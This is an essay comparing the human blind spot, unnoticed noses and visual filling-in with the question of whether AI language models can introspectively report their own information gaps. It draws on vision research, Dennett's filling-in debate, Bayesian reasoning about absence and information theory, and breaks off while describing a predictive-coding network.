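# Can a system's self-reports reveal its own blind spots? Visual filling-in and AI introspection compared

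## The blind spot, the nose and the question about AI

Each human eye has a blind spot, a region of its visual field where it sees nothing because light from that region falls on the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The French scientist Edme Mariotte documented it in the 1660s. People seldom notice it in daily life. They also seldom notice their own nose, although it is in view whenever their eyes are open. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may also lack some information or ability, which raises the question of whether it can report the lack. The two visual cases suggest different answers, because the eye sends no signal about what lies in its blind spot but does send one about the nose.

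### Finding the blind spot

A reader can find the blind spot of the right eye by drawing a small cross on white paper, closing the left eye, and holding the right eye about 30 cm directly in front of the cross. The reader then keeps looking at the cross while slowly sliding a dark dot, about half a centimetre wide, to the right. Roughly 8 cm from the cross, the dot vanishes and white paper seems to fill its place. The dot reappears farther out. It also reappears if the eye strays towards it, which is the usual reason the demonstration fails.

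The distance between the cross and the dot follows from trigonometry. The centre of the blind spot lies about 15° to the outer side of the line of sight. On a flat page at viewing distance D, a direction at angle θ from the line of sight meets the paper D × tan θ from the cross. With D = 30 cm and θ = 15°, that is 30 × 0.268, or about 8 cm. At 40 cm it is nearly 11 cm. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes a version for about 40 cm in which the dot is fixed and the reader moves their head until the dot disappears. This works because changing D changes the angle.

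The dot vanishes at different places for different people. *Controlling for Participants' Viewing Distance in Large-Scale, Psychophysical Online Experiments* reports that the near edge of the blind spot lay at 13.6° on average across 30 participants and ranged from 11.5° to 16.0°. On a page 30 cm away, that range is about 6 to 8.6 cm.

The cause is the optic disc, where nerve fibres from all over the retina gather and leave the eye. The disc has no rods or cones, the receptor cells that supply the eye's image. Some of the nerve fibres there do contain melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment, as *Blue light stimulation of the blind spot in human* explains, but they do not supply a picture of the dot. The disc is on the nose side of the retina. Because the eye's optics reverse the image, the blind region is on the outer side of the visual field, to the right for the right eye and to the left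 for the left.

Popular accounts often compare the blind spot's size with the moon's, but their figures differ. Live Science's *Why don't you usually see your nose?* gives a width of about 5° and calls this more than twice the size of the full moon. The moon is half a degree wide, so 5° is ten moons. Anatomical measurements are a better starting point. *Facts and Figures Concerning the Human Retina* (Kolb, 2005) gives the optic disc as 1.86 × 1.75 mm and one degree of visual angle as 288 micrometres on the retina. The blind spot is therefore about 6.5° × 6.1°, or twelve to thirteen moons side by side, a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length. Kolb also puts the near edge of the disc 11.8° from the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. Adding half the disc's width puts its centre at about 15°, the figure in the demonstration.

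Measurements based on what people say they can see give similar results but vary more. Ling, Silson and McIntosh (2021), in *Did you see it?*, describe a typical blind spot as 6° wide and 7° high, with its centre 16° to the side and 2° below the line of sight. The earlier studies in their table report widths from under 3° to over 10°. Part of this variation comes from method, because some experimenters looked for the largest circle that would disappear, which can't cover the whole of an oval blind spot. The largest sample comes from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Natural Blind Spot Location on Perimetry*, who used 11,449 eyes with normal-looking visual fields from patients at glaucoma clinics. The centre was 14.3° to the side on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4°.

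With both eyes open, the dot never disappears. Suppose the eyes are 6 cm apart and both look at the cross. The dot that the right eye misses then lies about 14° to the right of the left eye's line of sight. The left eye has working receptors for that direction, and its own blind spot is 15° to the left. This holds in general because the two eyes' fields overlap widely. Clinical Methods' *Visual Fields* (1990) reports that each eye's field reaches 60° towards the nose, well past the other eye's blind spot.

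When one eye is closed, it no longer supplies what the other eye's blind spot misses, yet people still do not see a hole. Urale, Puckett and colleagues (2022), in *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, attribute this partly to the visual system extrapolating from the surrounding area. The surrounding colour or pattern seems to continue across a region that sends no signal. This effect is called filling-in, but the term does not specify a mechanism, and researchers dispute how the brain produces it.

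### Why people do not notice their noses

Light from the nose reaches working receptors and the eye sends a signal, unlike at the blind spot, but popular explanations tend to group the two together. The Live Science article presents both as evidence that people see a model which the brain constructs. A person who closes one eye and looks straight ahead can see the nose as a blurred shape at the inner edge of the view. *Seeing further than your nose* (van Tonder, Zavagno and colleagues, 2013) describes the nose as covering only a little of the field when the eye looks ahead, and a good deal more as the eye turns towards it. Closing an eye is not necessary. Michael Webster, a vision scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, told Live Science that people become aware of the nose when they consciously try to see it.

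The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach drew this view in a picture published in 1886. It shows what his left eye saw as he lay on a sofa with his right eye closed: his headless body and the room beyond, framed by his eyebrow, nose and moustache. According to The Public Domain Review's *Self-Portrait by Ernst Mach (1886)*, an acquaintance had made Mach read a philosopher who posed the problem of carrying out "the self-inspection of the Ego" and answered that one carries it out immediately. Mach's drawing was a joking demonstration of how to do it. It includes his nose but has no blank patch for the blind spot, which he could not see. In a footnote to *Contributions to the Analysis of the Sensations*, Mach adds that a single flat drawing cannot represent the view with two eyes. With two eyes, people usually overlook the nose.

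Several things contribute to that. A review by Elio Quiroga Rodríguez of the Universidad del Atlántico Medio, quoted in Spalding's *Why Don't We See Our Own Noses All The Time?* (2026), begins with blur. The nose is too close for the eye to focus on, and some researchers have proposed that the visual system therefore does not treat it as an object in the surroundings. Work on how the two eyes' images combine lends this some support. *The blur horopter* uses the rule "sharp wins" for places where one eye's image is clearer than the other's, and *Stimulus dependence of interocular suppression* describes suppressing one eye's image as a way to make the clearer one more visible. But blur cannot be the whole explanation, because the nose is just as blurred with one eye closed, and then it is easy to see.

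Constancy also helps explain why people rarely notice the nose. Webster argues that they are normally unaware of it because they already know about it, and attending to it would waste effort. He compares it with the blood vessels in front of the eye's receptors, whose shadows go unseen until an optometrist's moving light makes them visible as dark squiggles. The comparison is inexact because the vessels keep their place on the retina, whereas the image of the nose shifts with every turn of the eye, as van Tonder and colleagues show. If the visual system discounts the nose because it is predictable, the prediction has to take the direction of gaze into account.

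The most important contribution here is binocular transparency, in which something that blocks the view of only one eye can look transparent because the other eye sees what is behind it. *Giving definition to see-through phenomenon of binocular vision* (Ophthalmology Times, 2018) describes a test. If you cover one eye, hold a finger upright in front of the other and look at something far away, the finger hides it. When you uncover the second eye, the distant object is fully visible again. Upright window bars have the same effect, but horizontal bars do not, because the eyes sit side by side and a horizontal bar blocks both at once. The nose is well placed for this effect because the part of the scene it hides from one eye is usually visible to the other. Davis, in *Color, Depth, and Size*, describes what remains of the nose in the corner of the eye as a ghostly outline.

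The background behind the nose looks complete because an eye is seeing it, so no guess is needed. At the blind spot with one eye closed, neither eye sees the region, so whatever the person reports there must come from somewhere else. Paying attention also brings the nose into view, but it won't show a person a hole in the white paper. The person discovers the blind spot when a dot disappears despite other reasons to believe it is still there.

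### Three situations

These examples, with one addition, give three situations that need separate names.

An *ignored signal* is information that arrives but does not normally affect what the person or system reports. The sight of one's own nose is an example. A change of attention or a direct question may be enough for the person or system to report such a signal.

An *unnoticed absence* is a place from which no information arrives and where nothing marks the information as missing. The space behind the head is a clear example. By Kolb's figures, the two eyes together cover about 200° from side to side. People see nothing in the remaining 160°, not even a dark band.

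*Invented content* is a definite report about a place from which no information arrives. In the demonstration, the person says that the paper is white where there is a dot. Invented content can still be correct, and it usually is in this case, because most of the time the paper really is white at that spot. Whether the visual system invents something at the blind spot or an absence just goes unnoticed depends on what filling-in is, and the person says "the paper is white" either way.

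Machines can produce invented content too. The Humphrey Field Analyzer, a common clinical device, starts its test by locating the patient's blind spot. If this step fails, or the operator skips it to save time, the device still returns a location, 15° to the side and 1° down. This value is plausible, and nothing in the result distinguishes it from a real measurement. Wang and colleagues therefore had to discard every eye that had it, although their statistical model suggested that about 920 eyes would really have had their blind spot there.

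When the location test fails, the analyzer warns the operator, but the warning does not appear on the printout. The device therefore has a *trace* of the failure, an internal difference that depends on whether a gap or fault is present. The printout lacks a *readout*, a path by which the trace affects what the system reports. Someone with only the printout could not tell whether the device had registered the fault.

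### The question about AI systems

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many can also take in images. A model writes about itself using the same process it uses to write about chemistry or Paris. Here a *gap* means any place where a system lacks information or ability, whether or not it notices.

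A *self-report* is anything a person or AI system says about its own states, abilities or limits. Self-reports are easily confused with reports about the world. "I cannot see that part of the paper" is a self-report, but "The paper is white there" is a report about the paper, and a person can be sure of it with no idea that they cannot see that part. Similarly, a model that gives a birth year for an obscure medieval bishop is reporting on the bishop, whereas it makes a self-report if it writes that it does not know the year.

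A self-report can be true without coming from looking inward. Anyone who has read Kolb's figures can say "I have a blind spot about 15° to the right" without ever detecting it. But blind spots vary between people, so no one can know from the average whether their own is centred at 12° or 17°. Likewise, a model that writes that it makes mistakes in long multiplication may be repeating what its training text contains about language models. *Introspection* here means self-report that depends on the system's own internal state and not only on general knowledge or on reading its own output. A convincing test therefore needs a gap that differs between systems or moments, so that the experimenter can check whether the report changes with it.

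The nose can support a self-report of this kind. *The Optical Information for Self-Perception (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 7)* (2026) summarises the psychologist James Gibson's view that the edge of the visual field, formed by the nose and eye socket, gives information about the observer in the same light that carries information about the surroundings. A person who sees their nose sweep across the scene gets a signal about their own head, but the optic disc sends no comparable signal about itself.

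An AI system can report a blind spot through introspection only if the gap leaves a trace inside the system and a readout connects that trace to what the system writes. If there is no trace, rewording the question won't produce an introspective answer, however sincere the reply sounds. The report will also miss the gap if a trace exists but has no readout.

Researchers can look for traces in a model far more directly than in a person. They can record its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. One common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and sorts the case by the total:

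score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on examples with known labels, such as questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. If the probe sorts new examples well, the activations contain information about the difference, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

Reports can also be measured for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence, about 80% are right. *Discrimination* is how well a report separates two kinds of case, here right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher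 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model attaches confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers, and 70% and 50% to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A model can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. If it states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. Its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but anyone who knew to set a threshold between 98% and 99% could identify all of them.

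## Why a system can fail to notice that information is missing

A person with one eye closed can look at a sheet of paper for a long time without noticing that the open eye sends no signal about one patch of it. One explanation is that the brain fills in the missing patch. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain may not need to, because the lack of input never caused it any trouble. Neuroscientists and other philosophers disputed this, and some of their arguments are good. But the dispute is about what neurons do, and it makes little difference to what a person can learn through introspection.

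### Dennett's argument

Dennett begins by distinguishing what a representation is about from the form it takes. An artist can colour a line drawing of a parrot with crayons, or a computer can store a colour value for every tiny square of it. Writing one number in each outlined region, as in a paint-by-numbers kit, takes less work. A single 4 on the wing is enough to convey that the whole wing is green, although nobody has coloured any of it. Similarly, the words "the moon goes round the earth" describe a continuous motion without moving themselves. So a person may see an unbroken expanse of white without there being an unbroken expanse of anything in their brain.

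Dennett's main example is a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Vision is sharp only near the line of sight, so a visitor can make out only a few portraits at a time, and the rest reach the brain as blobs. Yet the visitor sees a wall of Marilyns rather than a few surrounded by blobs. Dennett thinks the brain almost certainly does not hold hundreds of detailed copies. On his account, the visual system identifies one or two portraits, receives no evidence that the others are different, and labels the whole region "more of the same".

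The blind spot usually falls inside a region that already has such a label. If signals from inside the region contradicted the label, the visual system would revise it, but the optic disc sends no signals, so nothing contradicts the label. Dennett adds that people are just as unaware of the blind spot when they look at plaid as when they look at plain blue. Few would claim that the brain fills in a matching piece of plaid. If it can manage without doing that, it can also manage without filling in a piece of blue.

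Dennett says people don't notice the lack of input from the optic disc because the visual system has never received any from there, and so has never developed "epistemically hungry agencies" that demand it. When nothing arrives, "no one complains", meaning that no process in the brain compares what should arrive from that part of the eye with what does. He says that everyone therefore has a tiny bit of anosognosia, the condition in which patients are unaware of an impairment. He suggests that these patients have lost processes that would have registered the problem, whereas nobody ever had such processes for the blind spot.

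Dennett distinguishes lacking a representation of something from representing its absence. A guest list may leave Anna out, or it may have the entry "Anna: not coming". Someone who has only the first list cannot tell whether Anna declined or was never invited. The blind spot is like the first list, because nothing in the brain represents the patch of paper that falls there as missing. Dennett objects to the phrase "filling in" because it describes this omission as an act of supplying something.

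Finally, Dennett argued that introspection gives access to what the brain represents but not to how it does so. People can report that the page looks white all over, but they cannot tell by introspection whether the brain used one label for the page, stored a value for each point, or had nothing for the patch at all. Dennett accepted that only experiments could settle this, and he described a result that would impress him. In an illusion where red lines seem to fill the area around them with a pink glow, the experiment would show the colour spreading slowly outwards from the lines to the edge of that area.

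None of this explains why people overlook their noses, because the brain has all the processes that handle input from the part of the eye where the nose's image falls.

### Does the brain interpolate?

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran replied in the chapter *Filling In: Why Dennett is Wrong*. They held that the brain interpolates, estimating what lies in the gap from what surrounds it and adding that estimate to what the person sees. Crawford (2004) details their evidence in *Is What You See What You Get?*, although he sides with Dennett.

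Churchland and Ramachandran's best-known demonstration uses a field of identical rings. The viewer closes one eye and moves until the blind spot covers the hole in one of them. That ring now looks like a solid disc and immediately stands out from the others. They argued that if the brain assumed the region held "more of the same", the viewer should see one more ring, and that if the brain were just ignoring the region, nothing there should stand out.

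Dennett (1996), in *Seeing is Believing*, answered that the demonstration shows which evidence the visual system uses. In a version with yellow rings, "more of the same" could mean more rings, if the visual system used the whole pattern, or more yellow, if it used only the immediate surroundings. The viewer sees a yellow disc, so the visual system must have used the immediate surroundings first. It then treats the disc as one of the shapes on the page, where the disc stands out among the rings. This is a fair answer to the claim that the brain must have painted the hole yellow, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Dennett could have explained a ring as easily as a disc.

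Other demonstrations show that the completions follow rules. Crawford describes a bar that crosses the blind spot and looks continuous. A bar that enters the blind spot but does not come out looks no longer than its visible part, and two bars that would meet at a corner inside the blind spot do not appear to join. According to Scientific American, the first bar looks continuous because two short lines are unlikely to lie exactly opposite each other across the blind spot unless they are parts of one line. These rules are evidence of some kind of inference, but they do not show whether its result is a label or something more like a picture.

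*Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) points out that Dennett gave two different accounts. In one, the brain has no representation for the blind region, and later processing takes no account of the lack. In the other, the brain gives the region a label, which is itself a representation. The paper also separates two meanings of "filling-in". The term can describe what people experience, such as white paper without a hole, which nobody disputes. It can also describe what neurons do, which needs separate evidence. A seamless experience does not prove that the neurons form a seamless picture, but it is equally wrong to conclude that they never do because some people have argued for it badly.

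Pessoa and colleagues thought the evidence for neural filling-in was strong in some cases. One of their examples involves a gradual spread, like the result that Dennett had said would impress him, but this spread runs inwards from an edge. Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama flashed a bright disc for 16 milliseconds and followed it with a pattern of thin lines. When the lines came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, the middle of the disc looked much darker. Later lines made little difference. The farther the lines were from the disc's edge, the later they had to appear to have their greatest effect. These results fit a signal that travels inwards from the edge at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second and that the lines can block on its way. At that speed, a signal would take 20 to 28 milliseconds to cover 3°, roughly the distance from the edge of the blind spot to its centre. If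 the brain simply attached one label to the whole region, we would have no reason to expect a larger region to take longer.

The disc in this experiment fell on working receptors, so the result does not show that the same thing happens at the blind spot. One of Ramachandran's observations, which Dennett quotes, also seems to conflict with the result. Volunteers stared until a grey square away from their line of sight faded into its yellow surroundings. When a thin black ring suddenly appeared in the middle of the square, the inside of the ring looked yellow too, and Ramachandran concluded that "filling in" was merely a metaphor. Timing may explain the difference, since Paradiso and Nakayama's lines also had little effect once the brightness had enough time to spread.

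In a comment printed with the article by Pessoa and colleagues, Dennett acknowledged that they had corrected some of his errors, which he blamed on his ignorance of earlier research. He added that effects that take longer than about 200 milliseconds cannot contribute to normal vision, because the eye seldom stays still that long. This is a reasonable objection to effects that build up over several seconds of staring, but brightness spreads quickly enough to fall within that limit.

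If Churchland and Ramachandran are right, the brain constructs a patch of white that resembles the white around it, so a person cannot pick it out by looking. If Dennett is right, there is no patch, and nothing represents the lack of one. The person says "the paper is white there" in both cases. Pessoa and colleagues make the same point about the wallpaper. Even if the brain did copy a detailed Marilyn all over some internal map, they write, it "would not seem that way to you either". An experimenter who records from the right neurons may be able to determine which account is right, but the person cannot do so by introspection.

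Dennett reports that people are surprised, even incredulous, to learn that the brain need not contain every Marilyn Monroe portrait they see on a wallpapered wall, because they had assumed that whatever they see in detail must be in their heads in detail. In *Ships in the night*, Akins and Winger (1996) argued that if people have direct access to what their brains represent, Dennett needs to explain how they can also misdescribe their own visual experience.

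### Concluding that something is absent

"The paper is white there" implies that there is no dot there. In *Distinguishing absence of awareness from awareness of absence*, Mazor and Fleming (2020) separate two states. A person who fails to see a dot has an absence of awareness, while a person who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the page has no dot has an awareness of absence. Inferring that there is no dot from not seeing one requires an assumption about oneself.

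The psychologist Matan Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, illustrates this with a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells no durian and begins to conclude that the shop has none. To check that their nose is working, the shopper sniffs a mandarin, finds that it smells as it should, and becomes more confident that there are no durians. The mandarin is evidence only about the shopper's sense of smell, but the conclusion depends on that sense because it rests on the thought "I would have noticed it".

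Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability that a thing is present before anyone looks, and let d be the detection rate, the probability of noticing the thing if it is there. Assume for simplicity that the observer never sees things that are not there. After a failure to detect it, the probability that the thing is present is

P(present | not detected) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

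Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put a dot on the page, so p = 0.5. The observer sees no dot and believes they would notice one 95% of the time (d = 0.95), so they put the probability of a dot at 0.025 / 0.525, or about 0.05. But if the place where the dot would go is in the blind spot of their only open eye, the true value of d is 0, and the formula gives 0.5 / 1, the same 0.5 they started with. Looking gave the observer no information, but they became about 95% sure that there is no dot, and their only mistake was using 0.95 for d.

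This error is hard to discover in daily life. If only one page in a hundred has a dot at that place, the observer will put the probability of a dot at about 0.0005 when it is really 0.01. That estimate is twenty times too low, but "there is no dot" will still be true 99 times out of 100.

The dot demonstration exposes the error because, like the mandarin, it tests the detector on something the person already knows is present, but this time the detector fails. Suppose someone starts out 99% sure that they see normally at that place, with d = 0.95, and gives a 1% probability to being blind there. When a dot they know is present vanishes once, the probability of blindness rises to about 17%. If the trials are independent, it rises to about 80% after the second time and about 99% after the third. A person can therefore learn about the blind spot without ever sensing it.

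Beliefs of this kind affected what people concluded in an experiment that Mazor describes. Fritz Strack, Jens Förster and Lioba Werth led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and led others to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, the participants who thought common words were easier to remember were more likely to classify them as new, apparently because they reasoned that they would have remembered seeing them.

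People can also underestimate their own abilities. A back-to-front N among ordinary Ns draws attention immediately, so someone who doesn't see one at once could safely stop looking. Participants instead keep checking letter after letter before reporting that there is none. Mazor calls this a possible blind spot in their model of themselves. This mistake only slows the search, whereas overestimating d produces false confidence.

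Whether people can adjust for a failure seems to depend on what caused it. When experimenters make a target hard to see by degrading the image, people who report no target often cannot tell whether they missed one or there was none. When experimenters instead leave the image alone and distract the viewer, for instance by showing the target just after another one that needs attention, people are more confident in a "no" when the target really is absent than when they missed it. A plausible explanation, which Mazor takes from earlier work, is that people can monitor lapses of attention but not a blockage of incoming signals. That would fit the fact that people can find their nose by attending to it but can't find their blind spot that way, though these experiments tested neither.

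Some absences are easy to notice. Barnett and Fleming (2026) mention a friend who is late to a café and the silence after birds stop calling. Mazor's example is the missing J in a row of letters that goes from I to K. In each case, something leads the person to expect a particular thing at a particular time or place. These expectations play the role of Dennett's hungry agencies, and the visual system has no such expectations for the optic disc.

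### What a revealing self-report requires

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a language model receives a contract with page 7 missing, and a user asks whether the contract has an arbitration clause. The model says no. That answer is sound only if the model would have found the clause if there were one, and it would not have found a clause on page 7. The model's self-report can reveal the gap by introspection only if four conditions hold.

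1. *There is a trace.* If the page numbers jump from 6 to 8, or a sentence breaks off, the loss of the page can show up in the model's activations. But if the pages have no numbers and page 7 began and ended with whole paragraphs, the remaining text may be exactly what a complete, shorter contract would contain. The same text produces the same activations, and then there is no trace at all.

2. *The trace reaches the report.* The activations may differ at the jump from 6 to 8 while the model still gives the same answer about arbitration. In that case there is a trace but no readout.

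3. *The report identifies the trace correctly.* The model might respond to the jump by writing that whoever drafted the contract numbered its pages carelessly. Something has affected the report, but the user still does not learn that a page is missing.

4. *The report beats what an outsider could infer from the output.* Suppose the model's answers become vague whenever a page is missing. Anyone who reads the answers can then guess that something is wrong, and the model could make the same guess by reading back what it has just written. A warning on that basis may be useful to the user, but it isn't evidence of introspection.

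Information theory gives the conditions about the trace and the readout an exact form. Let G stand for whether the gap is present, S for the internal state that the gap affects, and R for the report. The mutual information I(G;R) measures, in bits, how much the report reduces uncertainty about the gap on average. It is 0 when the report has no statistical connection with the gap. If the gap can influence the report only by way of the internal state, the three form a chain, G → S → R, and

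I(G;R) ≤ I(G;S)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. To derive it, write the information that S and R together give about G in two ways:

I(G;S) + I(G;R|S) = I(G;R) + I(G;S|R)

I(G;R|S) is the information the report adds about G for someone who already knows the internal state. In a chain, the report adds nothing, so this term is 0. Since I(G;S|R) cannot be negative, I(G;R) cannot be larger than I(G;S).

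For example, suppose an experimenter removes a page from half of all contracts, at random. Some internal state of the model matches the truth 90% of the time, whether or not a page is missing, so the state contains about 0.53 bits of information about the gap, I(G;S), out of a possible 1. If the report matches that state 80% of the time, it matches the truth 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and contains only about 0.17 bits, I(G;R). Better training might bring the report closer to 0.53 bits, but no processing of the same internal state can raise it above that. If the state contains no information about the gap, the report can't contain any either.

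Mutual information does not cover the condition about identifying the trace. A model that wrote "nothing is missing" whenever a page was missing, and "a page is missing" whenever the contract was complete, would score a full bit. Someone who knew about the reversal could always tell from its reports whether a page was missing, but anyone else who believed them would be wrong every time. The measure also requires a gap that varies, so a report that a normal eye has a blind spot carries no mutual information.

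Finally, the inequality holds only if the gap has no other path to the report. Often it does have one, such as a published account of the gap or a user who tells the model that page 7 is missing. The person or model also stores this kind of knowledge internally. If S included it, the inequality would still hold but would not separate introspection from hearsay, so S must mean only the state that the gap itself causes. A correct report of a gap is therefore weak evidence of introspection until someone has ruled out the other paths. Removing a page at random helps, because nothing in the model's training data could reveal which contracts would lose one.

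## Laboratory experiments on filling-in at the blind spot

A normal eye has a blind spot, but an experimenter can control what falls into it. Showing the same picture to one eye or the other puts part of it in the blind spot on one trial and on working receptors on the next. If people's choices or brain activity differ between the two, the blind spot has affected them. Experiments have found both kinds of difference, even though the participants saw nothing missing.

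### Choosing between seen and filled-in stripes

In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (2017), Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues showed volunteers two striped discs at once, one on each side of a cross. Some discs had a small inset in the middle, with stripes at right angles to the rest. The volunteers kept their eyes on the cross and pressed a key to choose the disc without an inset.

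Shutter glasses made each striped disc visible to only one eye. A disc on the left could be shown to the left eye, so that its centre fell in the blind spot, or to the right eye, which saw all of it. The volunteer saw a disc on the left either way. Volunteers had marked their blind spots by moving and resizing a flickering circle until it vanished. The blind spots were just under 5° wide, while the discs were 9.6° wide and the central insets 2.4°. An inset in the blind spot disappeared, and the stripes seemed to run straight through.

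An eye tracker aborted any trial in which the gaze strayed more than 2.6° from the cross. This limit alone would not have kept the insets hidden, because a shift of about 1.3° is enough to bring an inset's edge out of the blind spot. The trials with both discs in blind spots are a better check. In those trials, an inset in one disc did not affect the volunteers' choices, so they were evidently not seeing it.

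When an inset was in plain view, the volunteers chose the disc without one 98.8% of the time. In the important trials, one disc was in a blind spot and the other in full view, and both looked continuous. In most of these trials the discs were identical. The sensible choice is the disc in full view, because only the other one could be hiding an inset. However, the 24 volunteers in the first experiment preferred the disc in the blind spot by 15 percentage points (the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, was 8.5 to 21). Ehinger and colleagues had expected them to choose the disc in full view or have no preference. Someone with no general preference for left or right would choose the blind-spot disc about 65 times in 100. In some trials that disc did contain an inset, so choosing it was wrong.

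The preference might come from the blind spot's location rather than from filling-in. Each blind spot is in the outer half of its eye's visual field, where vision is somewhat better than at the same distance on the nose side, so people might prefer any disc in the outer half. Ehinger and colleagues ran four more experiments to test this and other explanations. The table gives the preferences in percentage points.

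| Experiment | Volunteers | Preference for the disc in the blind spot | Preference for a disc elsewhere in the outer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 2 | 27 | 12.5 | 6.6 (above the blind spot) |
| 3 | 24 | 13.2 | 2.9 (nearer the cross), 4.8 (farther out) |
| 4 (task reversed) | 25 | −7.7 | not tested |
| 5 | 24 | 14.5 | 5.8 (above the blind spot) |

People seem to have a small preference for the outer half, but the blind spot adds to it. With the reversed task left out, the combined preference for the blind spot was 13.8 points, 9.4 points more than for other places in the outer half. The comparison in experiment 2 is weak on its own because the experimenters added nine volunteers after the first 18 gave an unclear result, which raises the risk of a false positive. The difference appeared again in experiments 3 and 5.

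In experiment 4, the volunteers had to choose the disc that did have an inset, and they tended to choose the one in full view. This rules out a general preference for whatever is in the blind spot. Experiment 5 tested whether the volunteers had learned that discs in the blind spot always look continuous, because insets there are never visible, and chose those discs for that reason. The experimenters stopped showing visible insets at the outer comparison location as well. If learning were the cause, the preference for that location should have risen to match the one for the blind spot, but it stayed at about 6 points.

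These figures come from 100 observers screened for careful reporting. Of the 175 people recruited, 56 failed the screening test, which required them to report insets reliably.

The location of a disc affected the volunteers' choices, so some internal difference between filled-in and fully visible stripes must have influenced their responses. The chance of detecting an inset was almost 1 in full view and 0 in the blind spot, but the volunteers chose as if the blind spot were more reliable. The difference therefore affected their choices in the wrong direction, as a sign of good evidence would.

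Someone who knew about the bias could still use a person's choices to help guess which disc is in the blind spot. If the blind-spot disc is equally likely to be on either side and the person chooses it 64% of the time, each choice carries about 0.06 bits of information about which disc it is. The volunteers were only judging stripes, so their answers were not self-reports. Nothing in the results suggests that they could have used this information to locate their own blind spots.

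### Activity in the visual cortex

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly through an area called V1, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The part of V1 that corresponds to one eye's blind spot still receives input from the other eye. If researchers cover that other eye or have it look at something else, they can observe what the neurons do without their usual input.

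Matsumoto and Komatsu (2005), in *Neural Responses in the Macaque V1 to Bar Stimuli With Various Lengths*, recorded from such neurons in monkeys. They kept one end of a bar outside the blind spot and varied the position of the other end. People who looked at similar bars experienced the usual completion, in which the bar suddenly looked whole and much longer once its far end emerged on the other side. Some of the monkeys' neurons began responding much more strongly at the same point, even though the bar covered only slightly more working retina than before. The increase was too large to explain by adding the responses to the bar's separate parts.

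This result is hard to reconcile with one of Dennett's two accounts, that the visual system does nothing about the missing region. But it doesn't show that V1 paints in the missing piece point by point. That would need many neurons that each cover a small area. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, note that some of the neurons active during filling-in respond to large regions that extend well beyond the blind spot. Komatsu, Kinoshita and Murakami (2002), in *Neural responses in the primary visual cortex of the monkey*, found the responding neurons in the deep layers of V1.

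According to Weil and Rees, V1 neurons responded 12 milliseconds later to stimuli in the blind-spot eye than to stimuli in the other eye, possibly because the signal first goes to V2, the next visual area, and then returns. Whatever its cause, the delay is a trace, because it depends on whether the eye supplied the information directly. No experiment has shown that the delay affects what a person or a monkey reports.

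Brain imaging in humans has produced different results for V1. When Urale and colleagues moved bars across the blind spot, no participant reported that the bars split in two, yet the matching region of V1 did not respond. The later study *Extrastriate activity reflects the absence of local retinal input* (2023) also found that early visual areas simply reflected the missing input while people experienced filling-in. Later areas responded more to stimuli shown to the eye with the blind spot than to the other eye, but this difference did not depend on filling-in. The paper concludes, in agreement with Dennett, that later areas may just discount the missing input.

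The recordings and the images may both be right. An electrode picks out single neurons, but imaging measures changes in blood flow that reflect the activity of many, so it could miss a weak response from a few neurons in the deep layers. The species and stimuli also differed. Whether human V1 takes part in filling-in will remain unclear until someone uses both methods on the same task.

Whether the brain carries a trace of the gap is easier to answer. The imaging found a difference between the eyes beyond V1, which could be such a trace even if the brain never constructs the missing piece. The inactivity in V1 is a more doubtful candidate. Neurons can also be inactive because nothing of interest is in view, so later areas could use the inactivity as a sign of a gap only if they could distinguish the two cases.

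In an earlier experiment, Ehinger and two colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp to measure how the brain reacts when a prediction made across an eye movement turns out to be wrong. According to Ehinger and colleagues' summary, the low-level error signals were the same for seen and filled-in content, but the higher-level ones differed markedly. They took this to mean that the brain keeps some record of how imprecise the filled-in content is. Fifteen of the 24 volunteers in their first experiment with striped discs had also taken part in the earlier study. If their interpretation is right, the volunteers preferred the unreliable disc even though their brains held information that could have led them to avoid it.

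### A model in which no error corrects the guess

Predictive coding is a theory of how such a mistake could arise. It holds that each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back only the prediction errors. In *Predictive Coding*, Raman and Sarkar (2016) built a network on this principle and found that it filled in a blind spot, though no part of it was designed to do so.

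The network takes an image of 30 × 30 pixels. Level 1, which stands for V1, has nine modules of 64 neurons, each covering an overlapping patch of 12 × 12 pixels. Level 2 stands for V2 and has a single module that covers the whole image. Raman and Sarkar trained the network on 100,000 small pieces of six photographs of natural scenes, and in the process the neurons in level 2 became tuned to features such as long bars and curves. For each new image, the network repeats these steps until its activities settle:

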